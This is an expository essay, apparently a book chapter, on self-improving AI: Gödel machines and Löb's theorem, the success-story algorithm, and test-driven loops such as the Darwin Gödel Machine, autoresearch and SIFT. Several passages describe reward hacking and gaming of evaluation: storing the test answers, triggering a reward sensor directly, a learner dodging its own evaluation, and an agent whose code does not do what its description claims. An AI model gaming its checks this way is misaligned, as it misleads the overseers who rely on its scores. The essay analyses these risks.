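Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine can be unable to adopt a better program. Suppose its current program earns 1 unit for certain, while a candidate, available only now, earns 2 units if a program P runs forever and nothing if P ever finishes. P works through everything that follows from the machine's own axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, P never finishes, so the candidate is better. But a proof that the candidate is better would also prove the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out, so the machine has to keep its current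 program.

Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and replies that people can't do much in such cases either. This understates what people can do, because they often act on strong evidence without proof. Most mathematicians, for example, believe that the axioms they use are consistent, although they can't prove it from those axioms, and many would act on that belief. A Gödel machine can act on strong evidence only if its axioms let it derive a theorem about expected utility from that evidence.

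The example is contrived, and a machine with a limited lifetime would more often miss an improvement because the proof was too long to find in time.

### Rice's theorem and the missed improvements

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend on what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. "Scores higher than the current version" is such a property if the score depends only on what the program computes.

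In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider automatic gates, which are programs that always finish and either accept or reject a proposed change. For any such gate, they construct a candidate program on which the gate gives the wrong answer. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a program is better if it outputs 1. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better or rejects a real improvement. A standard theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code.

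Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, because another program can try every possible sequence of coin flips and compute how often the gate accepts. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues also wrote their main theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

This result doesn't rule out the Gödel machine, because the machine isn't designed to judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. A gate that requires proof is sound when its axioms are true, but it can't be complete, and in their setting it misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list everything the gate would ever accept by working through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the true improvements, because that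 would sometimes require establishing that the current version runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the first list and so list all the improvements, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem rarely hinders ordinary engineering, where people routinely prove useful facts about particular programs. Schmidhuber adds that a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events. Moser and colleagues make a similar point more precisely, showing that if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for at most a fixed number of steps, it can find an improvement whenever one of them has a higher score within that limit. The self-defeating candidate now runs out of time, because it runs the gate inside itself and the gate takes longer than the limit.

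### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In the date example, the new version deleted the proof searcher. A self-improving system would normally keep one, and then the old version has to show that the new version's later decisions will be good, usually without knowing what they will be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the ability to trust a future self in this way "Vingean reflection" and describes an obstacle to it that comes from Löb's theorem.

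Write □φ for "the system can prove φ". A system trusts itself about φ if it can prove □φ → φ, that is, "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem applies to any formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

So a system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

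1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if the system can prove L, then φ". Gödel's methods provide such a sentence.
2. If the system could prove L, it could check that proof, and so prove that L is provable. L would then give it φ. The system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, the system also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Putting the two together, it proves "if L is provable, then φ".
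4. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can check this proof as well, and it concludes φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build successors. Suppose an agent acts only after proving the action safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor in general, the agent must prove, for every action a, that if the successor proves a is safe, then a is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the agent would be proving that its own safety proofs are correct. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is safe, including destroying itself, so its proofs would be worthless. If its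 axioms are sound, it can't give this general approval.

The agent could approve a successor with a weaker set of axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor would then need an even weaker successor, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

Simply letting the agent trust its successor causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. For example, an agent might have to press a button, but be free to do it on any day. Today it leaves the button alone because it trusts tomorrow's version to make sure the button gets pressed. Each later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

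Several ways round the obstacle give up some part of the original aim:

- **Limit the successor.** *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a successor that may think but not act, or a machine that can rewrite only some of its code. In practice, a new searcher could propose changes while the old checker still had to approve them. The checker then becomes part of what Hofstadter called the inviolate level.
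- **Weaken belief.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know what they know, which blocks step 2 of the proof. This may suit people and other agents with imperfect self-knowledge, but it is less natural for a proof searcher, which can always recheck a proof it has found.
- **Use probabilities.** A system that makes estimates and revises them when it meets new arguments might be able to trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls this plausible but doesn't prove it. In *seeking collaborators*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant gave up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough.

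None of these gives an agent everything it would need to replace its own judgment freely. *Embedded Agency* notes that results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome instead of the best one. Löb's theorem matters less to a system that keeps a fixed checker and proves each change separately.

### What cheaper proofs would change

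In the 2006 revision of his paper, Schmidhuber answered the objection that AI systems couldn't prove non-trivial theorems without human help. This objection is much weaker now, because AI systems write long proofs that computers check.

Their skill matters because Schmidhuber's initial searcher is extremely slow. It tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has ten instructions and the right program is twenty instructions long, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running the program alone. A model that gave the program a probability of one in a thousand would cut that factor to about a thousand. The model needn't be reliable, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

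Faster search therefore makes proofs much easier to find, but it doesn't make anything newly provable. An experiment in Lu (2026), *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, illustrates a similar difference. A search program had to repair small logic programs by changing some of their operators, and an exact checker tested each attempt. When every operator in programs with eight inputs could be changed, blind search and a search that learned from failed attempts could both reach the same 2,187 targets. Blind search needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average, while the search that learned needed about 10. When only some of the operators could be changed, 81 targets were within reach, however good the search. A Gödel machine's axioms limit what it can prove in the same way that the restriction on operators limited which targets the repair program could reach, so faster search doesn't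 remove the limits set by incompleteness and Löb's theorem.

### What someone still has to write down

A proof about the date program is only as good as its axioms about dates, computers and rewards. Some improvements need very little description, such as a new routine that always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps, because the old routine defines what counts as correct. A proof that the two agree can support a real speed-up if the hardware behaves as the axioms describe. Schmidhuber suggests handling hardware faults by proving that statements hold with some probability, but the designers would still have to supply the fault probabilities.

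Proof is a weaker signal when the improvement depends on the outside world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about goals in the environment depend on assumed prior probabilities. Suppose two programs need to decide whether 03/04/2025 puts the day or the month first. Both have seen eight unambiguous dates, six of them with the day first. One program's prior counts as two earlier dates, one of each kind, so it puts the probability of day first at 7/10. The other's prior counts as ten earlier dates, nine of them with the month first, so it puts the probability at 7/18. The programs make opposite choices, and each can validly prove that its own is better, so at least one is acting on a valid proof of a wrong conclusion. After a hundred dates in the same proportion, both would choose day first.

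The utility function is the hardest part. If it counts only the ten original tests, storing their answers is a provable improvement, and the Gödel machine can make the same worthless change the date program made in round 4. If reward arrives through a sensor, and the axioms describe a way to trigger the sensor directly, the machine may prove that triggering it is the best action.

A reasonable-looking formula can also go wrong gradually. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that a gate judges by how many tasks they solve within a time limit, when what matters is how many they solve at all. With four tasks, it goes like this:

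| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each update provably raises the timed score while the true score falls. This happens even though every proof is correct and no candidate tricks the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically testing again with a longer limit, which would reveal this loss but not one that the longer test also failed to measure.

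Even a system that could rewrite its own standard would need someone to supply the first one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes a version of the Gödel machine whose axioms and utility function come from outside, as data that the program can read but not change. The standard for sorting a list may fit on one line, but no comparable formula exists for giving good advice or doing good research, and "universal intelligence", a proposed measure of general ability, is disputed. Later systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the one in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use tests instead of proof.

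## A record of reward before and after each change

A learner that can't prove a change useful can make the change anyway and see what happens to its reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues built such a learner in the 1990s, using a rule they called the success-story algorithm. The learner logs every change it makes to itself, and the algorithm later undoes a change unless reward has come in faster since. Schmidhuber (2020) writes in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* that the method relied on statistical evidence and couldn't guarantee optimal changes, and that this led him to design the Gödel machine.

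### The stack and the test

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life that begins at time 0 and never restarts. Its policy is a table of probabilities for choosing its next action. Some actions affect the outside world, and others change the policy itself. The task system and the improver share this table, so a change to it can affect how the learner does its task, how it makes later changes, or both.

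Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities on a stack, a list whose newest entry comes off first. At occasional checkpoints, the algorithm tests recent changes, then stores a tag with the current time and the total reward so far. Changes made between one checkpoint and the next share a tag, and the algorithm keeps or undoes them together. In the simplest case, a single change follows each tag.

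The changes that belong to the newest tag survive a checkpoint if

(R(t) − R(t₂)) / (t − t₂) > (R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁)

Here t is the current time and R(t) is the total reward received since time 0. The newest tag dates from time t₂, and the next surviving tag below it dates from t₁. If there is no tag below it, t₁ and R(t₁) are both 0. The left side of the inequality is the average reward per unit of time since the newest tag, and the right side is the same average since the tag before it. If the inequality fails, the algorithm restores the old probabilities, discards the tag and tests the next one down. It stops when a tag passes or the stack is empty.

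Suppose the learner made one change at time 40, when its total reward was 5, and another at time 80, when the total was 16. It reaches a checkpoint at time 100 with a total of 20.

| Period | Reward | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Since the change at time 40 | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Since the change at time 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

The change at time 80 has a rate of 0.20, which is below the 0.25 for the change at time 40, so the algorithm undoes it. It then compares the rate for the change at time 40 with the rate over the learner's whole life, which is 0.20. It keeps that change because 0.25 is higher.

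The two periods in each comparison overlap, but the test amounts to comparing the reward rate after a change with the rate between the previous surviving change and that one. For example, the learner earned 11 units between times 40 and 80, a rate of 0.275. The 0.25 in the table is the time-weighted average of that rate and the later rate of 0.20. The later rate can exceed the average only if it also exceeds 0.275.

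### Credit for a change to learning

The date program discarded its better editing routine because the routine converted no dates. The success-story algorithm can keep such a change. Suppose the program earns 0.1 units of reward per step, and at time 40, just after a checkpoint, it changes its editing routine. Its reward rate stays the same until time 60, when the new routine finds a better way to read dates and the rate rises to 0.3. By time 100 the total is 4 + 2 + 12 = 18. The average rate since time 40 is 14/60, or about 0.23, compared with 0.18 since the start, so both changes stay. The algorithm doesn't need to determine which change converted the dates, because it counts all the reward that followed the new routine, including reward from later changes that the routine made possible.

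The record also counts all the time, including the time spent learning. An elaborate learning procedure uses up steps in which the program might have gained reward, so it has to increase later reward enough to make up for the loss.

But the result depends on when the checkpoint comes. At time 60 the total is 6, and the rate is 0.1 both since the change and over the learner's whole life. A checkpoint then would undo the new routine just before it began to increase the reward. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, the first report on the method, therefore gave the learner an instruction that controls when the tests resume, because reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and because two changes may help together when either alone would do harm. By delaying the tests, the learner can keep such a pair of changes, which it could lose if it tested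 each one separately.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, adds that the learner automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the statistics are reliable. This could happen, but the learner gets reward only for its tasks, not for reliable statistics. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that controls when it is evaluated can also temporarily avoid evaluation.

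### The experiments

Their main experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The learner could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the squares to its left and right were free. It looked for short programs that would lead it to each goal, trying more probable programs first and giving them more time. It began with the four nearest goals, and the experimenters added one more after every ten rounds.

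The experiment compared three versions of a program search. The first used fixed probabilities for choosing instructions. The second raised the probability of the instructions in each successful program, which changed how it searched for the next one. The third did the same but used the success-story algorithm to evaluate those changes. Because the probabilities guide every later search, the algorithm was evaluating changes to an improver, although the rule for adjusting the probabilities stayed fixed.

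| Version | Steps to find all seven goals the first time | Steps in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 27,820,000 | not reported |
| Adaptive | 289,000 | 1,820,000 |
| Adaptive, with the success-story algorithm | 230,000 | 873,000 |

Adaptation alone produced most of the gain over fixed search, cutting the first search for all seven goals almost a hundredfold. The success-story algorithm then roughly halved the computation for the whole run. These figures are for the best learning rate found for each version. The learning rate controls how far one success shifts the probabilities. The algorithm made a bigger difference at other rates. With it, the learner solved every task at every rate tried, from 0.01 to 0.95, but without it only small rates worked. With the algorithm, 63 changes were still in force at the end of the run, compared with 996 in the version that never undid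 anything. On the four easiest goals, fixed search was the fastest of the three, since there was little to learn.

In one episode, after the learner found the fifth goal, its probabilities strongly favoured the exact program that had worked there, and it went a long time without reward. The algorithm then undid some of the recent changes. This made jump instructions, which let a program repeat its own steps, more probable again, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

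Schmidhuber and colleagues also tested a learner that wrote its own changes. It had seven simple instructions, including add, multiply and "increase this probability". It had to compute a series of formulas to within 0.0001, starting with x + y and ending with (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it computed the last formula almost perfectly. The researchers estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials. About 200 of the learner's roughly 500,000 changes survived. It soon used its self-changing instruction much more often, then much less once there was nothing left to learn.

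That comparison favors the method, because the experimenters gradually moved the learner on to harder formulas as its reward improved, and random search had no such help. The count of self-changing instructions doesn't show that the learner got better at changing itself, and the experimenters say it gives only a vague idea of what was going on.

In a further experiment, two agents in a large space with obstacles had to fetch keys and open doors for each other to reach a goal. At first, one of them reached it about once in 300,000 cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average time to reach it fell by a factor of 60. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, could not solve the task.

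The 1994 report includes a comparison with self-modification switched off. In a small maze, the learner that could change itself took 79.7 steps per trip to the goal at the end of its life, while the one that couldn't took 12,637 on average. Because the second learner could not learn at all, the result shows only that learning beat acting at random. To measure what undoing changes contributed, Schmidhuber would have needed a third learner that changed itself and kept every change. The 1997 maze experiment includes such a learner, so it is better evidence for the algorithm.

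A later test was less favourable. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) put a learner much like the 1990s one in difficult mazes for 80 million steps, and by the end it was earning only 2 to 3% of the best possible reward. A neural network with a memory, trained by a fixed rule, reached about 40%. When the self-changing learner could call on such a network, it reached 40 to 50% under the same success-story test. The original learner seems to have had more trouble finding good changes than judging them. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey co-written by Schmidhuber. They write that early systems had to search through low-level code, and that language models have greatly narrowed that search.

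### What else could have raised the reward

In the example of the date program, the new editing routine got credit for a better way to read dates that the program found 20 steps later. If the routine had been useless and the program would have found the better way anyway, every number in the example would be the same, and the algorithm would still keep the routine. The algorithm counts everything that comes after a change, which lets it credit changes that improve later learning but also leads it to credit changes that merely happened to come first.

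Schmidhuber conceded in 1994 that the learner never has proof that a change caused an increase in reward, and that a change that looks useful may be a fluke. He did not consider this a catastrophe, because a useless change would typically survive only if later, useful changes made up for it, and the learner could always change the same probabilities again.

A change that has no effect can easily pass a checkpoint by luck. Suppose each step brings one unit of reward with probability 0.1 whatever the learner does, and the learner has earned exactly 0.1 per step so far. It makes a change that has no effect, and the next checkpoint comes 20 steps later. The change passes if those steps bring three or more units, which happens about 32% of the time. It would probably fail a later checkpoint, unless a useful change raised the reward rate first. The 2019 maze study found some evidence of this problem.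 The number of surviving changes peaked suddenly at the end of the learner's life, because the most recent ones had faced only a few tests.

The world can also change at the same time as the learner. If the tasks get easier just after a useless change, the algorithm keeps the change. If they get harder, it may undo a good change, and then the older changes beneath it. In the worked example, suppose all reward stopped at time 80 and the next checkpoint came at time 130. The algorithm would undo the change at time 80, because its reward rate would be zero. It would then undo the change at time 40, because that change's rate of 11/90 would be just below the whole-life rate of 16/130. It would do this even if the reward had stopped for reasons unrelated to either change.

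A small re-implementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, ran into this problem. Its learner had to reach the four corners of a tiny maze, one after another. Each move to a new corner temporarily lowered the reward and made the learner undo many earlier changes, until the programmers gave every change at least 200 steps before its first test. With that fix, the learner reached its goal in 83% of attempts late in each task, averaged over ten runs. It reached the goal in 70% with no undoing, and in 100% when it started from scratch at every new corner. The maze was so easy that relearning took little time, so the comparison shouldn't count heavily against the algorithm. But it does suggest another reading of the 1997 episode with the fifth and sixth goals. Reward may have become scarce partly because the sixth goal was harder to find, and undoing recent changes may have helped because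 it made the learner less committed to its old solution when the task changed.

Harm that appears late is harder to deal with because the algorithm always starts with the newest change and reaches an older one only after undoing every later change. If a change made at time 40 starts to do damage at time 1,000, the algorithm must undo any good changes made in between before it can undo the harmful one. In the 1994 experiments, the algorithm rarely undid anything but the ten most recent sets of changes, which Schmidhuber took as a sign that the older ones were stable. That may be right, but the order of testing protects old changes whether or not they are useful. Undoing a change also restores only the learner's probabilities, so any damage the learner has done in the world in the meantime remains.

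### The missing control

People with colds usually feel better a week after taking a pill, but they would have improved without it. A controlled trial therefore gives the pill to some patients and not to others over the same week, and assigns them at random so that the groups don't differ in some other way. The success-story algorithm has no control group. It compares two periods of one system's life, so the effect of a change gets mixed up with the effects of anything else that differs between those periods.

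The algorithm undid the change made at time 80 because reward fell from 0.275 to 0.20 afterwards. But suppose the tasks had become much harder at time 80. A copy of the learner without the change, facing the same tasks, might have earned only 2 units between times 80 and 100, while the changed learner earned 4. In that case, the algorithm would have undone a change that doubled the reward.

A parallel run would remove the effect of the harder tasks, because both copies would face them. Separating the effect of the change from luck would take several pairs of runs, and the runs would catch late harm only if they lasted long enough. Running two copies also takes at least twice as much computing as running one. The swap test applies the same idea to whole improvers.

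Schmidhuber left the control out because he wanted a method for a learner in a world that nobody can reset, which he summed up as "life is one-way". A robot in a building can't repeat the same afternoon, but much of today's software can be run again from the same starting point, at least on tasks that a computer can replay. Ren and colleagues describe edits to an agent's prompts, memory and tools as faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. If developers save a copy of an agent so that they can undo an edit, they can also run that copy alongside the edited version as a control.

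### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm does come with a guarantee. If the tags that survive a checkpoint date from times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tᵥ, from oldest to newest, then

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tᵥ))/(t − tᵥ)

The average reward since each surviving tag is higher than the average reward since any earlier surviving tag. This holds in every environment because the algorithm removes any tag that would violate the condition. In the worst case, it removes every tag, and the condition holds trivially because there are none left to compare.

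The inequality describes the learner's past, up to the latest checkpoint, and doesn't show what caused the reward. To act on it, the learner has to assume that changes that have looked useful so far will stay useful, as Schmidhuber and colleagues openly state. They don't promise that reward will keep rising from one interval to the next, that the learner will find the best policy, or that it will improve at any particular speed.

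The method also needs reward to be comparable across the learner's whole life. In the 1997 maze, the reward for reaching a goal was one unit divided by the length of the path to it, so even a perfect route to a distant goal earned less than a perfect route to a near one. A learner that moved on to distant goals could therefore look worse while becoming more capable. If reward falls whatever the learner does, a change that halves the rate of decline still fails the test. Schmidhuber and colleagues call such environments "unfriendly" and accept that the algorithm makes little sense in them. Competition doesn't always make an environment unfriendly. In one experiment, three agents chased one another, gaining a unit for each catch and losing one when caught, and all three accumulated changes that survived as their losses shrank.

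Finally, the reward has to measure what people want from the learner. If the date program's reward came only from its ten original tests, the program could pass every checkpoint by storing the answers to those tests.

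## Test scores as the signal

Most current self-modifying agents can repeat their tasks, unlike the success-story learner. They judge each change by running the new version on a fixed set of tasks and counting how many it completes.

Earlier self-modifying programs often needed a person to judge their results. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules. A test suite can automate much of that filtering.

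### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the result. It relies on tests because, they argue, nobody can prove in practice that most such edits are useful. The weights of its language model never change, so all the improvement has to come from the harness, the code around the model. The harness starts with only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole.

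A round on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
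4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks that the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After its first working child, the weight drops to 0.25. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05, so the system still picks it now and then.

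This acceptance rule is much looser than the date program's, and would have kept the better editing routine from round 3. The looser rule helped on SWE-bench, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

The agent both performs the tasks and improves itself, but it cannot change the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The process is therefore recursive only if an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself, which Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption.

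### What eighty rounds gained

After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The edits were fairly ordinary engineering. The agent gained a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the file, and it began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent scored about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked.

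Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced the gains most, because one bad edit then became the starting point for everything after it. The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most relevant to recursion, because that agent never changes. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement on each benchmark did not need recursion.

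The remaining points suggest that the edited agents had become better editors. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits, which suggests the same thing. But the full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor, and some of the difference in results may reflect the extra computing. The SWE-bench comparison also seems to rest on one run of each version. The Polyglot comparison is better supported in this respect, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 28% for the fixed editor.

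### How far the gains carried over

The 38% on Polyglot overstates the agent's ability, because those 50 tasks guided the search. The final agent solved about 69 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark. If it solved the same 19 of the original 50 as before, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The same calculation for the starting agent gives 14%. The score on tasks that played no part in the search therefore roughly doubled, a gain of about 14 points instead of 24.

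Answers could also have leaked more directly. The model that diagnosed failures on SWE-bench had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, so its diagnosis could in principle have included what the agent should hard-code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Results with other language models were mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the harness evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% and the original 19.0%. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot barely helped other models. It took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each difference is about three tasks out of 225 and could easily be luck, though Zhang and colleagues count it as evidence that the gains generalise. The original harness with Claude 3.5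 Sonnet also did slightly better than the evolved harness with o3-mini, the model used in that search, so changing the model helped about as much as 80 rounds of self-editing.

Transfer between benchmarks was lopsided too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one evolved there, while the Polyglot agent reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench. The gains held up well across programming languages. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on tasks that included them. That makes sense if most of the benefit came from better ways of viewing and editing files, which a programmer needs in any language.

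### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a much simpler loop called autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. adlrocha explains in *Auto-research* that the agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and its training code. The agent may not change a second file, which prepares the data and measures the result.

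In each trial, the agent trains the small model for five minutes and then measures its validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits, so a lower number is better. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it reverts the edit and tries something else.

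*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or one in 35. Applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model sped up its training by 11%. At five minutes each, 700 full trials would take over 58 hours, so either "two days" is a round figure or some trials ended early.

Kahn points out that this isn't quite self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model. The agent could learn from the record of earlier experiments, but nothing it found made it a better experimenter. Some critics thought Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent could write arbitrary code and search the internet.

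Autoresearch keeps only the edits that improve the score immediately, so, like the date program, it can miss edits that would help only later. The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that this can seriously limit progress. It matters less when a trial takes five minutes than when testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, because a loop that can run many trials can miss many good ideas and still improve. The five-minute limit also biases the search against changes that slow learning at first but produce a better model after a day of training. Trying the 20 changes on a larger model partly checked for this bias, since it showed that they were useful beyond the setting in which the agent had found them.

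### SIFT: ranking candidates before testing them

Choosing more carefully which agents to test can save money when testing is expensive. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) adds a second language model to the Darwin Gödel Machine's design as a judge. The system, SIFT, has the judge compare a new agent's code with that of up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive, one at a time, and pick the better one in each pair. The judge is not shown the benchmark tasks or any results on them.

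SIFT combines the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

So an agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT estimates the strengths that best fit all the verdicts so far, with an adjustment for agents that have had few comparisons. This ranking and the test scores determine which agents to edit next and which to test first. Editing continues while earlier agents are waiting to be tested.

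Ten comparisons cost 44 cents, whereas running 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6. With o3-mini doing the coding, SIFT scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The paper gives the cost as $87 for 20 rounds in one place and $150 for 30 rounds in another. A run with a small open-weight Qwen model cost $34 and raised the score from 20.0% to 31.1%.

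With o3-mini doing the coding, the judge raised SIFT's score by about five points, from 29.8%. But that judge, GPT-5.4, was much stronger than o3-mini. A weaker judge, GPT-5 mini, raised the score to only 31.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge of programming, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the setup isn't a pure case of a system judging itself.

Their experiment on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, is more surprising. They picked agents in different ways after the search and ran each one three times on all 89 tasks:

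| Agent | Score during search | Average on full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest score, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest score, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 25.0 of 89 |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 32.7 of 89 |

A loop that kept the top scorer would have raised its score from 14 to 19 tasks without any real improvement. With only 50 tasks, a few lucky passes can put the wrong agent first, which is a general hazard of picking the best of many noisy scores. The judge had also read the top scorer's code and found that its new checking step was off by default and that its rewritten command tool started afresh at every call, despite being described as remembering earlier ones. These results show that a test score can fail to reveal a fault that is visible in the code. They come from one search with the judge and one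 without, so they don't establish how often a judge would outperform test scores.

### Why code suits these loops

A computer can run code and compare the result with the one specified in a test. Someone has to write the test, but after that the computer can run it at any time for only the cost of computing. Programmers wrote many SWE-bench tests after fixing a bug, to make sure it stayed fixed, so a self-improvement loop that uses these tests is in effect reusing the programmers' judgment.

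An experimenter can also easily run code again, which provides the control that the success-story algorithm lacked. Language models answer somewhat differently each time, but more runs can settle a close comparison.

Finally, a bad edit does little harm in a sandbox, which keeps the program from affecting anything outside it. Nearly half of the children that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code, so the system discarded them and went back to the archive.

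Speeding up an existing program is a close to ideal use of test scores, as it was of proof. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. The agent ran Liquid's test suite to check that the program still worked and a benchmark to measure its speed. Willison (2026) reports that the proposed changes made Liquid 53% faster at reading and rendering templates, with 61% fewer memory allocations. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, so it gives weaker assurance than a proof, but it's far easier to obtain.

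Karpathy claimed that agents could improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". He is probably right, but what people care about may not improve along with the measure. Outside code, there is often no measure that can be evaluated efficiently.

### Where a fixed test runs out

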